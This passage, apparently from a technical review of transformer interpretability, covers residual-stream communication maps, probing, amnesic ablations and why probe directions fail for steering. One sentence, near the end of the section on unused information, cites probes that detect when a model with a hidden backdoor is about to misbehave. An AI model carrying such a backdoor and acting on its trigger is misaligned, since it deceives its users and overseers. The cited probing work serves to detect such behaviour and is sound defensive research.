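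Placing the signal in the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four. The researchers used the position of the correct answer to choose the region, so these gains show that later heads use the space, but not that the model could have found the right region by itself. In Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, they found one inhibition head that reaches a mover head mainly through a single part. The rest of the work relies heavily on what researchers already knew about GPT-2 small.

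### Mapping all the pairs in a model

Richard Zhe Wang's *The Communication Map of a Transformer* scores every pair of components in which the writer comes before the reader, rather than starting from a known circuit. The components include heads, MLP neurons, and the embedding and unembedding matrices. For two heads, the score, which Wang calls a coupling coefficient, is the same as the composition score. The map covers three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has about 630 million pairs and the largest Pythia model about 130 billion.

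Wang finds the chance level for a pair by randomly rotating one component's directions relative to the other's, while keeping the strengths with which the two read and write. The average of C² is then exactly 1/d for a stream with d dimensions, and Wang derives the variance too. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, only about 4 per cent of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations from this average. In the trained models, the figure is 70 to 89 per cent, averaged over the connections into keys, queries and values. For connections into keys in GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of pairs match better than chance and 34 per cent match worse. For connections into values, 25 per cent match better and 65 per cent match worse.

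These percentages overstate the alignment. With so many directions on each side, C² varies very little by chance, so even a slight alignment can be many standard deviations from chance. Wang reports one pair in GPT-2 that is 15.7 standard deviations above chance, whereas perfectly perpendicular heads would be 36 below. This implies a C of about 0.043, compared with 0.036 for chance. If most heads favour the same few directions, many pairs will score above chance without having a channel of their own. A pair that scores below chance may still have a narrow channel, as in the example with 63 perpendicular directions.

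The evidence from neurons is easier to interpret because each neuron has one read direction and one write direction. GPT-2 small has 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers. By chance, we would expect about 14 of these pairs to have an absolute cosine of at least 0.2 between the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction, and none to reach 0.5. Wang found 140,927 pairs at 0.2 or above, including 2,066 at 0.5 or above. On ordinary text, the activations of the pairs above 0.5 have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

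After 1,000 training steps in Pythia-160M, alignment was above chance in 61 per cent of head pairs for keys and 73 per cent for queries, and below chance in almost none. Pairs below chance became common only between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and for values they eventually made up 63 per cent of all pairs. A plausible reason is that components learn to avoid interfering with each other in the stream's limited space, but Wang leaves the cause open.

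To select individual connections, Wang compared each pair of heads with typical trained pairs of the same kind and the same number of layers apart. A procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent selected 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small. A clustering algorithm then divided the connected heads into five communities. One community had 30 heads, including all five of the model's main induction heads.

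Wang tested whether this community carries out in-context copying, or repeating a sequence from earlier in the text. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. In GPT-2 small, the loss falls from about 12.6 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) on the first block to 0.2 on the copy. This drop, called the induction gain, measures copying. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7 per cent of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.5 nats. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 per cent of the gain. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 per cent, so the community on the map includes other heads that contribute to copying.

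The ablation gave a similar result in GPT-2 medium, but the controls were weaker in Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. There weren't enough heads outside the community to match it layer by layer, so half of each control set came from the community, and these sets removed 90.5 per cent of the gain. Control sets of the same size drawn only from heads outside the community removed 2.9 per cent. In GPT-Neo, even random sets from outside the community removed 63.5 per cent, so that model provides little evidence either way.

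Neurons had a smaller effect. Freezing the 1,000 neurons with the strongest coupling into GPT-2 small's induction heads removed 19.5 per cent of the gain, while freezing matched random neurons removed 0.1 per cent.

### Few readers or many

The inhibition directions are known to guide mover heads, and on ordinary web text the inhibition heads are active mostly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. Many more components read some other writes. In GPT-2 small, heads and neurons in every layer read the token embeddings more closely than chance. The heads in layers 0 and 1 mostly write directions that many later heads read. Few components directly read the vectors that mark a token's position. Heads in layers 1 and 2 read them, but nearly all the others match them less well than chance.

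Wang also searched for the directions with the largest total coupling to all the heads and to the embedding and unembedding matrices. From the top ten, he chose the two with the most positional content relative to token content, because induction depends on position. He then deleted both directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding. Each table cell gives the share of the induction gain that the deletion removed, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text.

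| Model | Wang's two directions | Two directions of greatest variance | Two largest outlier coordinates | Two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% (+1.6) | 87.4% (+7.0) | 57.5% (+4.2) | 0.2% (+0.1) |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% (+3.4) | 88.5% (+7.7) | 71.2% (+5.1) | 1.3% (+0.1) |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% (+1.3) | 86.6% (+3.4) | −19.0% (+1.8) | 0.1% (+0.0) |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% (+8.1) | 42.0% (+3.8) | 35.4% (+2.4) | 3.0% (+0.2) |
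| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% (+9.7) | 78.0% (+7.2) | 83.5% (+6.9) | 0.2% (+0.0) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% (+8.6) | 84.5% (+8.2) | 36.5% (+8.4) | 0.2% (+0.0) |

Wang excluded GPT-Neo because deleting random directions removed 60 to 98 per cent of its induction gain. In the other six models, deleting two directions out of hundreds or thousands stops most copying, while deleting random directions has almost no effect. Wang calls the two directions the "induction-critical subspace", but the Pythia results don't support the selectivity this name suggests. A rise of 8.6 nats in loss means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 5,400, so the model has lost far more than its ability to copy. One of the deleted directions in Pythia-6.9B also lies close to the plane of the outlier coordinates (cosine 0.84), so some of the damage may come from disturbing normalisation. The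 evidence for a selective effect is stronger in GPT-2 small and large, where deleting the two directions raises ordinary loss much less than deleting the directions of greatest variance does.

The map shows which channels the weights make possible, but not which ones carry information on a given text, since a well-matched writer may rarely be active. The interventions test only copying, in models released between 2019 and 2023 with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The Pythia models also pose a technical problem because they rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between tokens, so the query and key matrices no longer combine into one fixed product. Merullo and colleagues list such models as a limitation of their method for this reason. Wang's formula uses the product without the rotation.

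### Interpreting a write by what its readers do

An accurate map of channels doesn't show what a particular write means. One way to find out is to follow the write through the later components that read it to the output. The usual shortcut, Logit Lens, multiplies a direction by the unembedding and lists the highest-scoring tokens, which gives only the write's direct effect. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) also includes what later components add in response.

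Suppose a feature writes (1, 0), and the unembedding reads the score for "forest" along (0, 1). The feature's direct effect on that score is zero. If a later neuron reads along (1, 0) and responds by writing (0, 2), the two writes add up to (1, 2), and the score for "forest" rises by 2. A person who looked only at the feature's direct effect would miss this increase.

For a whole model, Lee and colleagues calculate the token scores as

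s = Uᵀ(I + Jₙ) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁)v

where v is the direction the feature writes and U is the unembedding. J₁ to Jₙ describe the attention and MLP layers that come after the feature, in order. Each J is a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in a layer's output for a small change in its input, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the part of the write that passes the layer unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives the direct effect Uᵀv, then a term for each layer that responds to the feature, and then terms for layers that respond to other layers' responses. The derivatives depend on the text, and they are accurate only for small changes.

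Lee and colleagues tested Query Lens on SAE features from GPT-2 small, two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-1.7B. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Logit Lens gave unrelated fragments such as "resil" and "stru", while Query Lens gave "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF". The language model GPT-5-nano then rated how well each list of tokens fitted a single theme, from 0 to 10. Average ratings were between 4.1 and 5.1 for Logit Lens and between 5.3 and 7.0 for Query Lens. The ratings measure only coherence, so a highly rated list can still be wrong about what the feature does.

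To check the lists against the model's behaviour, the researchers steered the model by strengthening each feature on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens whose ranks rose the most. Query Lens had listed 9 to 15 per cent of these tokens, compared with 6 to 13 per cent for Logit Lens. Its relative advantage was greatest for features in early layers, which have more layers after them, but both methods were least accurate for those features. A second version of Query Lens works backwards from the direction a feature reads to the input tokens that activate it. Its lists contained 14 to 39 per cent of the tokens on which the features were most active, compared with 1 to 8 per cent for the corresponding version of Logit Lens. Including other components in the calculation therefore improves the predictions, although the predicted tokens still account for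 only a small part of the effect of steering.

Lee and colleagues also propose that each layer reads features through a low-dimensional subspace of its own. For each of the 66 pairs of layers in GPT-2 small, they fitted a map from 1,000 features in the earlier layer to the later layer's responses. Each map is a product BA, in which A keeps 64 combinations of the input's coordinates and B turns them into a response. The maps' column spaces, which contain the directions of the responses, overlapped much more for maps into the same layer than for maps into different layers. But a layer could respond along similar directions while reading from the whole stream, so testing the hypothesis would require comparing the row spaces, which come from A. They also fixed the number 64 in advance, so it isn't evidence of how narrow the subspaces are.

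### From matched weights to meaning

These experiments could not have refuted claim A, which follows from the architecture and is equally true of an untrained model. They do show that knowing components communicate through the stream tells us little about which components read a particular write. Components in every layer read the embedding, while a weak part of an inhibition head's output can matter a great deal to one mover head.

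The evidence supports Claim B. The matches are close to chance before training and appear early in it, and changing some of the matched directions changes later attention and output. But a match doesn't show whether the write directions or the read directions adapted, and later layers may have learned to read the embedding without changing it much. One could separate the two effects by freezing the later layers of a partly trained model, continuing to train the earlier ones, and measuring whether their writes move towards the frozen read directions. According to the gradient calculation, they should do so wherever this lowers the loss.

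The composition score can't settle claim D because it depends only on strengths and angles. It stays the same if we rotate the whole stream, and it would be just as high for a channel that carried something no person could name. Merullo and colleagues found a head in layer 8 whose strongest part closely matches the mover head, but they needed other evidence to work out its purpose. The head attends strongly to "pork" from "eating" but not from "drinking", so they suggested that it marks relevant context for copying. But when they added its write direction to the stream, the effect on the mover head varied between examples.

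People can interpret some channels. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* reports interpretable low-rank subspaces for matching queries with keys, including some for semantic categories. A channel isn't necessarily interpretable just because many components read it. Many heads read the two directions that Wang deleted, but his experiments don't establish what a high or low value along either one means. The inhibition direction has few known readers, yet its sign simply indicates whether to avoid the first name or the second.

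## Information that a probe finds and the model does not use

Researchers who can't interpret a stream vector with one tool may succeed with another, so anyone who calls the stream readable or unreadable has to specify the reader. Probes, which researchers train to read the stream, recover a great deal of information from it, including some that the model's later layers seem not to use. Someone could cite this as support for claim D, arguing that people and models get different information from the same vector.

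### Information for a particular reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents a measure of information that depends on what the reader can compute. It motivates the measure with the example of an army that intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages carry full information about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but someone without the key learns almost nothing from them.

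Let X be a stream vector, Y a property such as grammatical number, and V the family of functions available to the reader. Each function f in V takes a vector x and gives a probability for every possible value of Y. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any function f in V can reach, where f[x](y) is the probability f gives to the correct value y when its input is the vector x. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average without the vector as input. If singular and plural are equally common, the average without the vector is 1 bit. If the best function in V always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 when it has the vector, the average falls to −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, so the vector contains 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits of usable information. When V includes every possible function, usable information equals Shannon mutual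 information.

The amount of usable information in a vector depends on what reads it. In the same-sign code for grammatical number, a stream with two coordinates represents singular as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and plural as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with all four equally common. No linear probe can do better than assigning a probability of 0.5 to each answer, so the vector contains 0 bits of information about number that a linear probe can use.

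A small MLP can extract the full bit. One neuron computes a + b, another computes −a − b, and both set negative values to zero. Their sum is 2 for singular and 0 for plural. If the MLP adds this sum to the stream along a third direction, a linear probe can then read the number too. The computation has created usable information, although computation cannot increase information by Shannon's measure. Xu and colleagues point out that this fits the usual view that each layer of a deep network extracts more informative features from the previous layer's output.

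Attention heads and probes also differ in how much of the vector they receive. A head in GPT-2 small computes its values from only 64 dimensions of the stream. If a feature's direction is perpendicular to those dimensions, the values contain no trace of the feature, even if a linear probe on the whole vector recovers it perfectly. Whether a person can read the stream depends on their tools. They would learn practically nothing from the 768 raw numbers, but could read "singular" off the output of a probe.

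A model may not use all the usable information in a vector. Usable information is defined by the best function in a family, such as MLPs of a certain size, but a trained layer is one fixed function. The MLP in layer 20 of a particular model may extract something different from what the best MLP of that size could. A probe's accuracy has the same limitation, because researchers trained the probe to find the property, while the model was trained on a different objective.

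### Control tasks

By 2019, researchers had used probes to find parts of speech, syntax and much else in language models. One worry was that a flexible probe could learn the task by itself, using the vector only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, to predict parts of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence.

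In the control task, each word has a random tag, so a probe can predict the tags only by memorising them word by word. If it does this well, its success on the real task may also come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

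Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe predict both the real and the random tags.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, although the real word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best solution is then to memorise each word's tag, which makes the task a poor match for language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A more complex probe adds to this number, so memorising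 the labels takes more bits.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now often design them around a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (The scale is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.)

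A selective probe is good evidence that the vector encodes the property in a form the probe can read. Testing whether the model also uses it requires an intervention.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information that probes find in BERT to test whether the model uses it. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's last hidden vectors and projected out the directions the classifier used. They repeated this with new classifiers on the edited vectors until a classifier could do no better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

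Removing any large part of a vector makes BERT's predictions worse, so as a comparison they also removed the same number of random directions. They ran the test with the word to be predicted visible in the input, and again with it masked, as it usually is in BERT's training. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after each removal. With nothing removed, it correctly predicted about 94 per cent of visible words and 57 to 58 per cent of masked ones.

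| Property | Probe accuracy (visible) | Visible: random removal | Visible: property removed | Masked: random removal | Masked: property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
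| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

There is good evidence that BERT uses coarse parts of speech. Removing them lowers accuracy far more than removing random directions does, and when Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tag back and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered fully. The evidence is much weaker for dependency labels (a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object), although they count these labels as important too. Their procedure removed a nominal 738 directions from a vector with 768 dimensions, and for masked words, removing random directions was exactly as harmful.

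BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries, although they became the standard example of information that a probe finds and the model does not use. Elazar and colleagues removed this information from BERT's last layer and measured how accurately the model predicted words. When the word was masked, removing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. When the word was visible, removing them raised accuracy slightly, but BERT has little to work out when the word is in its input. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which they examine in a separate experiment.

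They also report no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of removing it. With only six properties, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general. But the table shows that a probe can score 85 per cent on a property whose removal has little effect, so high probe accuracy is not enough to infer that the model uses a property.

### Depth and distance in bracket sequences

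Nobody knows in advance which properties BERT needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on a task where this is known. The input is a sequence of nested brackets of 20 types, and a closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. After "( [ { }", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]". The models had two layers with one head each and up to 64 dimensions. They chose the correct closing bracket in at least 98 per cent of cases where the matching brackets were ten or more positions apart.

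Sharma and colleagues trained linear probes to predict depth (the number of brackets currently open) and the distance between pairs of brackets in the nesting structure. The correlation with the true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Distance was at best weakly decodable, because the probe's predictions had a larger squared error than always guessing the average.

Removing the depth directions from the stream did not lower accuracy in harder versions of the task. Removing eight distance directions lowered it by 0.015 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while removing eight random directions lowered it by 0.485. By contrast, blocking the second layer's attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by only 0.014.

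The models therefore seem to find the right bracket through attention and to ignore depth and distance. However, in another experiment in the same paper, Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the second layer's queries and keys, and attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They don't report the effect of removing random directions in this test, so some of the drop may come from damage that removing any directions would cause.

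The two results are compatible if the ablations affected different components. The researchers trained the probes on the stream after the final block and appear to have ablated it there too. At that point, only the unembedding still reads the stream, and it could well not use directions that the second layer had used to direct its attention. A finding of "not used" applies only to components after the ablation.

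### Counting objects in an image

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. They studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional token, CLS, collects information from the patches for the final classification. They trained the model to count up to ten black squares and rectangles, and it made no errors on their test images.

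They then patched vectors between runs on two images, one with objects A and B and one with only A. In the middle layers, moving A's vector from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. Object A was in both images, so its vector must have carried information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes recovered the count from such vectors only weakly. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were over 90 per cent accurate, but patching these tokens no longer changed the answer.

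The final-layer result is largely due to the architecture. A standard vision transformer classifies from the CLS token alone, so nothing uses the object tokens after the last block. The object tokens probably contain the count because every position passes through the same weights, so training that helps a layer compute the count at the CLS token can make it compute the count elsewhere too. This is a counterexample to the extreme version of claim B, in which components write only what later components use.

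The middle-layer result is harder to interpret. Huang and Chang trained each probe on three quarters of their 1,000 images, with one object token per image, so it had about 750 examples to learn weights for 768 dimensions. A larger dataset might have made the count easier to decode. The vectors may also hold only a rough count, something like "more than one", and a probe trained to predict exact counts would score badly on that. When the researchers patched the rectangle's vector from a three-object image into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3.

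### Right answers behind wrong ones

Language models can also give a wrong answer while a probe recovers the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, then ask for the first key's word. Filler text separates these parts and repeats the wrong word 12 times. The answer comes from a list of about 50 words, so random guessing would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

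With 256 tokens of filler, the model answered 20 per cent of 800 prompts correctly. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on half of the prompts to predict the right word from the final-layer stream vector at the answer position. They tested it on prompts from the other half where the model had chosen a wrong word from the list. The probe's accuracy was 0.739, compared with 0.083 for a probe on a middle layer.

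The unembedding is also a linear map, applied to the same vector after normalisation. So a linear probe with different weights found the right word in about three quarters of the cases where the unembedding ranked another word first. The comparison favours the probe, which had to handle only one kind of prompt, while the unembedding must work for all text.

The probe did worse on harder prompts. With 512 tokens of filler, the model got every prompt wrong and the probe's accuracy on errors fell to 0.390. In another task, where the prompt assigned several words to the same key and asked for the first, the probe's accuracy was 0.354 with 256 tokens and 0.124 with 512. So many of the errors on harder prompts may occur because the right word never reaches the answer position in a clear form.

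Karim and colleagues corrected most errors by restating the right assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can therefore do the task when the information is nearby, but this result doesn't show that it began to use what the probe had found.

### Decodable against used

Huang and Chang's model shows all four combinations of whether the number of objects can be decoded and whether the model uses it. Because the cases concern the same property, they are easier to compare than results from different models.

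| | Used | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable** | CLS token, final layers: probe accuracy above 90%, and patching changes the answer | Object tokens, final layers: probe accuracy above 90%, but patching has no effect |
| **Weakly or not decodable** | Object tokens, middle layers: probe accuracy low, but patching changes the answer | CLS token, early layers: probe accuracy low, and patching has no effect |

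No later layer reads the final-layer object tokens, so they are a safer example for the upper right cell than the CLS token in the middle layers. Probes recover the count from that CLS token with over 90 per cent accuracy, and patching it has no effect, but the model may still use the count there. The object tokens still carry information about the original image at that stage, and later attention layers can write it to the CLS token again after the patch.

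Which cases fall in the lower row depends on the choice of probe. A nonlinear probe, or a linear one trained on more data, could move a case to the upper row without any change in the model.

### When an ablation changes nothing

One objection is that a second copy of the information may make up for the one the researchers changed, as the CLS token illustrates. Elazar and colleagues keep removing directions until linear classifiers can no longer find the information, which removes extra linear copies in the same vector but not nonlinear copies or copies at other positions.

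An ablation can also fail to remove the information it targets. In the bracket study, a linear probe on the stream identified the bracket to be matched with 100 per cent accuracy, but removing the probe's direction had a much smaller effect than blocking attention to that bracket. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model uses this information in the attention pattern rather than in the stream.

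That can't be the whole explanation. Attention passes its results on only through the residual stream, and the model's output at a position depends only on the final stream vector there. A model that reliably picks the right closing bracket out of 20 must have the bracket's type in that vector. The ablation therefore left enough of this information for the unembedding to use.

This weakens the similar results for depth and distance. The comparison with random directions shows that the removed distance directions contained little that the output depended on. But the distance probe's predictions correlate at only 0.35 with the true distance, so the probe may have found only part of the model's distance information, if the model has any.

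Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show that the repeated projections Elazar and colleagues used to remove a property also make random changes to the vectors, and find that two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, are more targeted. Mean projection removes the direction between the average vectors of two classes, while LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the property.

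In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models yes-or-no questions about imaginary situations that contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer supported by the prompt in at least 96.9 per cent of cases, but the models gave that answer in only 35 to 52.5 per cent. Ding and Zhang also found that different interventions on the same model produced very different results.

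To test whether Qwen2.5-7B used the information, Ding and Zhang compared its output on pairs of prompts with cause and effect reversed. Removing one direction from the stream at layer 27 reduced the difference between the outputs by 96 per cent. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, and LEACE reduced the difference by only 22 per cent. However, they had found the first direction by looking for the main difference between the vectors in such pairs. Removing it makes the vectors in each pair more alike, whatever the direction represents, so part of the large effect comes from how they chose the direction.

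Changing the value along that direction, without removing it, shifted the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole vector with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57 per cent of the wrong answers. But layer 27 is the last or second-to-last layer of this 28-layer model, so the replacement may just have copied in the other question's answer. A researcher could therefore count the same information as used or unused, depending on which of these experiments they ran.

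A positive result is usually more informative than a null one. If researchers swap one value for another and the output changes as they would expect from the new value, a backup copy can't explain the change. Null results become more convincing when the same method succeeds on information the model is known to need, and when a new probe on a later layer confirms that the removed property hasn't reappeared.

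### Whether unused information supports claim D

Claim D doesn't follow even if we accept every null result. The experiments would show that later computation doesn't use some of the information people can decode. Claim D needs evidence about the information that later computation does use, and the same studies suggest that people can understand at least some of it. BERT uses parts of speech, which are familiar grammatical categories. The bracket models use the type of the last unclosed bracket, which is easy to understand and which a linear probe decodes without error.

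The middle-layer object tokens in the counting model come closest to supporting D, because the model uses information there that the probes barely recover. But Huang and Chang could still describe the effect of that information, which moves the answer towards the count in the image the information came from. A probe may also fail because it was trained to detect the wrong category, as researchers found with models trained on the board game Othello.

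These studies do weaken the opposite inference, that a successful probe explains the model's behaviour. Someone could correctly read the count from the final-layer object tokens and still be wrong to think that the answer depended on it. For some purposes this doesn't matter. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detect when a model with a hidden backdoor is about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99, although the probes' training examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Such a probe can raise an alarm whether or not the model uses the direction it reads, as long as that direction still predicts the behaviour on new inputs.

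## Why a direction that can be read may not work for writing

A linear probe's weights form a vector with as many entries as the stream vector, so researchers can add it to the stream as well as take a dot product with it. But adding it often has no more effect than adding a random vector, even when the probe is almost never wrong. For example, if a probe detects whether a statement is true, adding its weight vector may not make the model treat a false statement as true. One possible reason is that the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, which removal and patching experiments can test. Another is that the direction that best reveals a variable usually differs from the direction the stream moves in when the variable changes.

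### Three directions for one variable

Suppose a two-dimensional stream vector is

x = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1)

Here s is the signal, such as +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and the model writes it along (1, 0). The noise, n, is everything else that varies along (1, 1), and it is usually much larger than the signal. With n = 10, the stream vector is (11, 10) for a singular subject and (9, 10) for a plural one.

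A probe with weights (1, 0) would output 11 for the singular subject, but it would also output 11 for a plural subject with n = 12. The best probe has weights (1, −1). It outputs 11 − 10 = 1 for the singular subject and 9 − 10 = −1 for the plural one, and it recovers s exactly for any n. The second coordinate contains no signal, and its weight of −1 serves only to subtract the noise.

Suppose a later component reads along (1, 1), so that it receives 21 for the singular subject. Adding 3 × (1, −1) changes the stream vector from (11, 10) to (14, 7), and the component still receives 21. Adding 3 × (1, 0) instead changes the vector to (14, 10), and the component receives 24. The probe's output rises from 1 to 7 after the push along (1, −1) but only to 4 after the push along (1, 0), so it is a poor predictor of which push will affect the model.

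Other components would respond differently. One that reads along (1, −1) responds twice as strongly to a push along the probe direction as to a push along (1, 0). The input to one that reads along (1, 2) increases when s rises in an ordinary run but decreases under a push along (1, −1), so steering with the probe direction would have the opposite of the intended effect.

The write direction is a safer choice because it matches what the model does. When s rises by 1 in an ordinary run, the stream vector moves by (1, 0). Any component that responds to this change will respond in the same way to an artificial push along (1, 0). The probe direction has no such guarantee, because training adjusted the model's writes and reads to each other, while researchers fitted the probe afterwards for a different purpose.

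### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings and want to know where a signal comes from. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues distinguished between a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, and a pattern, the way the signal appears in the data. They showed how to get from one to the other:

a = Σw

where w is the filter, a is the pattern and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies this formula to brain scans and explains that a classifier's weights may reflect correlations among its inputs rather than the sources of the activity.

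If s and n in the example are independent, with variances of 1 and 100, the covariance matrix has rows (101, 100) and (100, 100). Multiplying it by the filter (1, −1) gives (101 − 100, 100 − 100) = (1, 0), which is the direction the model writes in.

When there are two classes, researchers can also estimate the pattern by subtracting one class's average stream vector from the other's. For a probe fitted by least squares, the pattern Σw is exactly proportional to this mean difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the weights, pattern and mean difference for 150 logistic probes. The pattern and the mean difference had a median cosine of 0.99, close to the exact match that least squares would give. The probe weights were far from both, and their median cosine to the pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights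 also varied more when the researchers refitted the probes on different parts of the data.

A pattern also has a drawback, because it includes whatever varies with the signal. If singular subjects tend to come with larger n, so that s and n have a covariance of 0.5, the filter still reads s exactly, but the formula for the pattern gives (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). Pushing along this direction also changes the noise, and the change in behaviour may come from that.

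### Lagged Coupling

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether steering with a probe direction becomes more effective as a model trains. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Of the four families of tasks, one was a simple contrast between answer formats, and the other three involved distracting cues, misleading prior expectations, or related but wrong structure.

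For each of the 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task family, Xun trained a logistic probe on the residual stream at one layer. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own answers became informative much later. Xun measured them by the answer margin, which is the designated answer token's score minus that of its strongest competitor. In the 12B model, the margin's AUROC was 0.524 at step 1,000, little better than guessing, and 0.909 at the end of training.

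Xun then scaled the probe's weight vector to length 1, added it to the stream at the same layer, and compared the change in the answer margin with the changes from random vectors of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance, so the single positive result (z = 2.49, in the 12B model at step 8,000) is unremarkable, and it had disappeared by step 16,000.

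The other four results outside the range are harder to dismiss. All are negative, and all come from steps 1,000 and 2,000. In Xun's full results, z is negative for every model at both checkpoints, 12 cases in all. Early in training, pushing towards the answer along the probe direction seems to make the answer slightly less likely, much as it would for the component that reads along (1, 2).

Xun preregistered two hypotheses, and the results for both were indeterminate. The first was that the onset of the measured abilities shifts with model size. The estimated slope was 0.24, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87. The second was that the abilities change consistently over training. Three models showed a trend in the same direction, one of them by a margin of less than 10⁻¹¹, and three showed no clear trend. A third analysis found that larger models are harder to steer away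 from their prior expectations, though the confidence interval only just excluded zero. A replication on two OLMo-2 models found smaller effects in the same direction. Under the preregistered rules, its result could be rated no higher than "weak" because it covered fewer than three model sizes.

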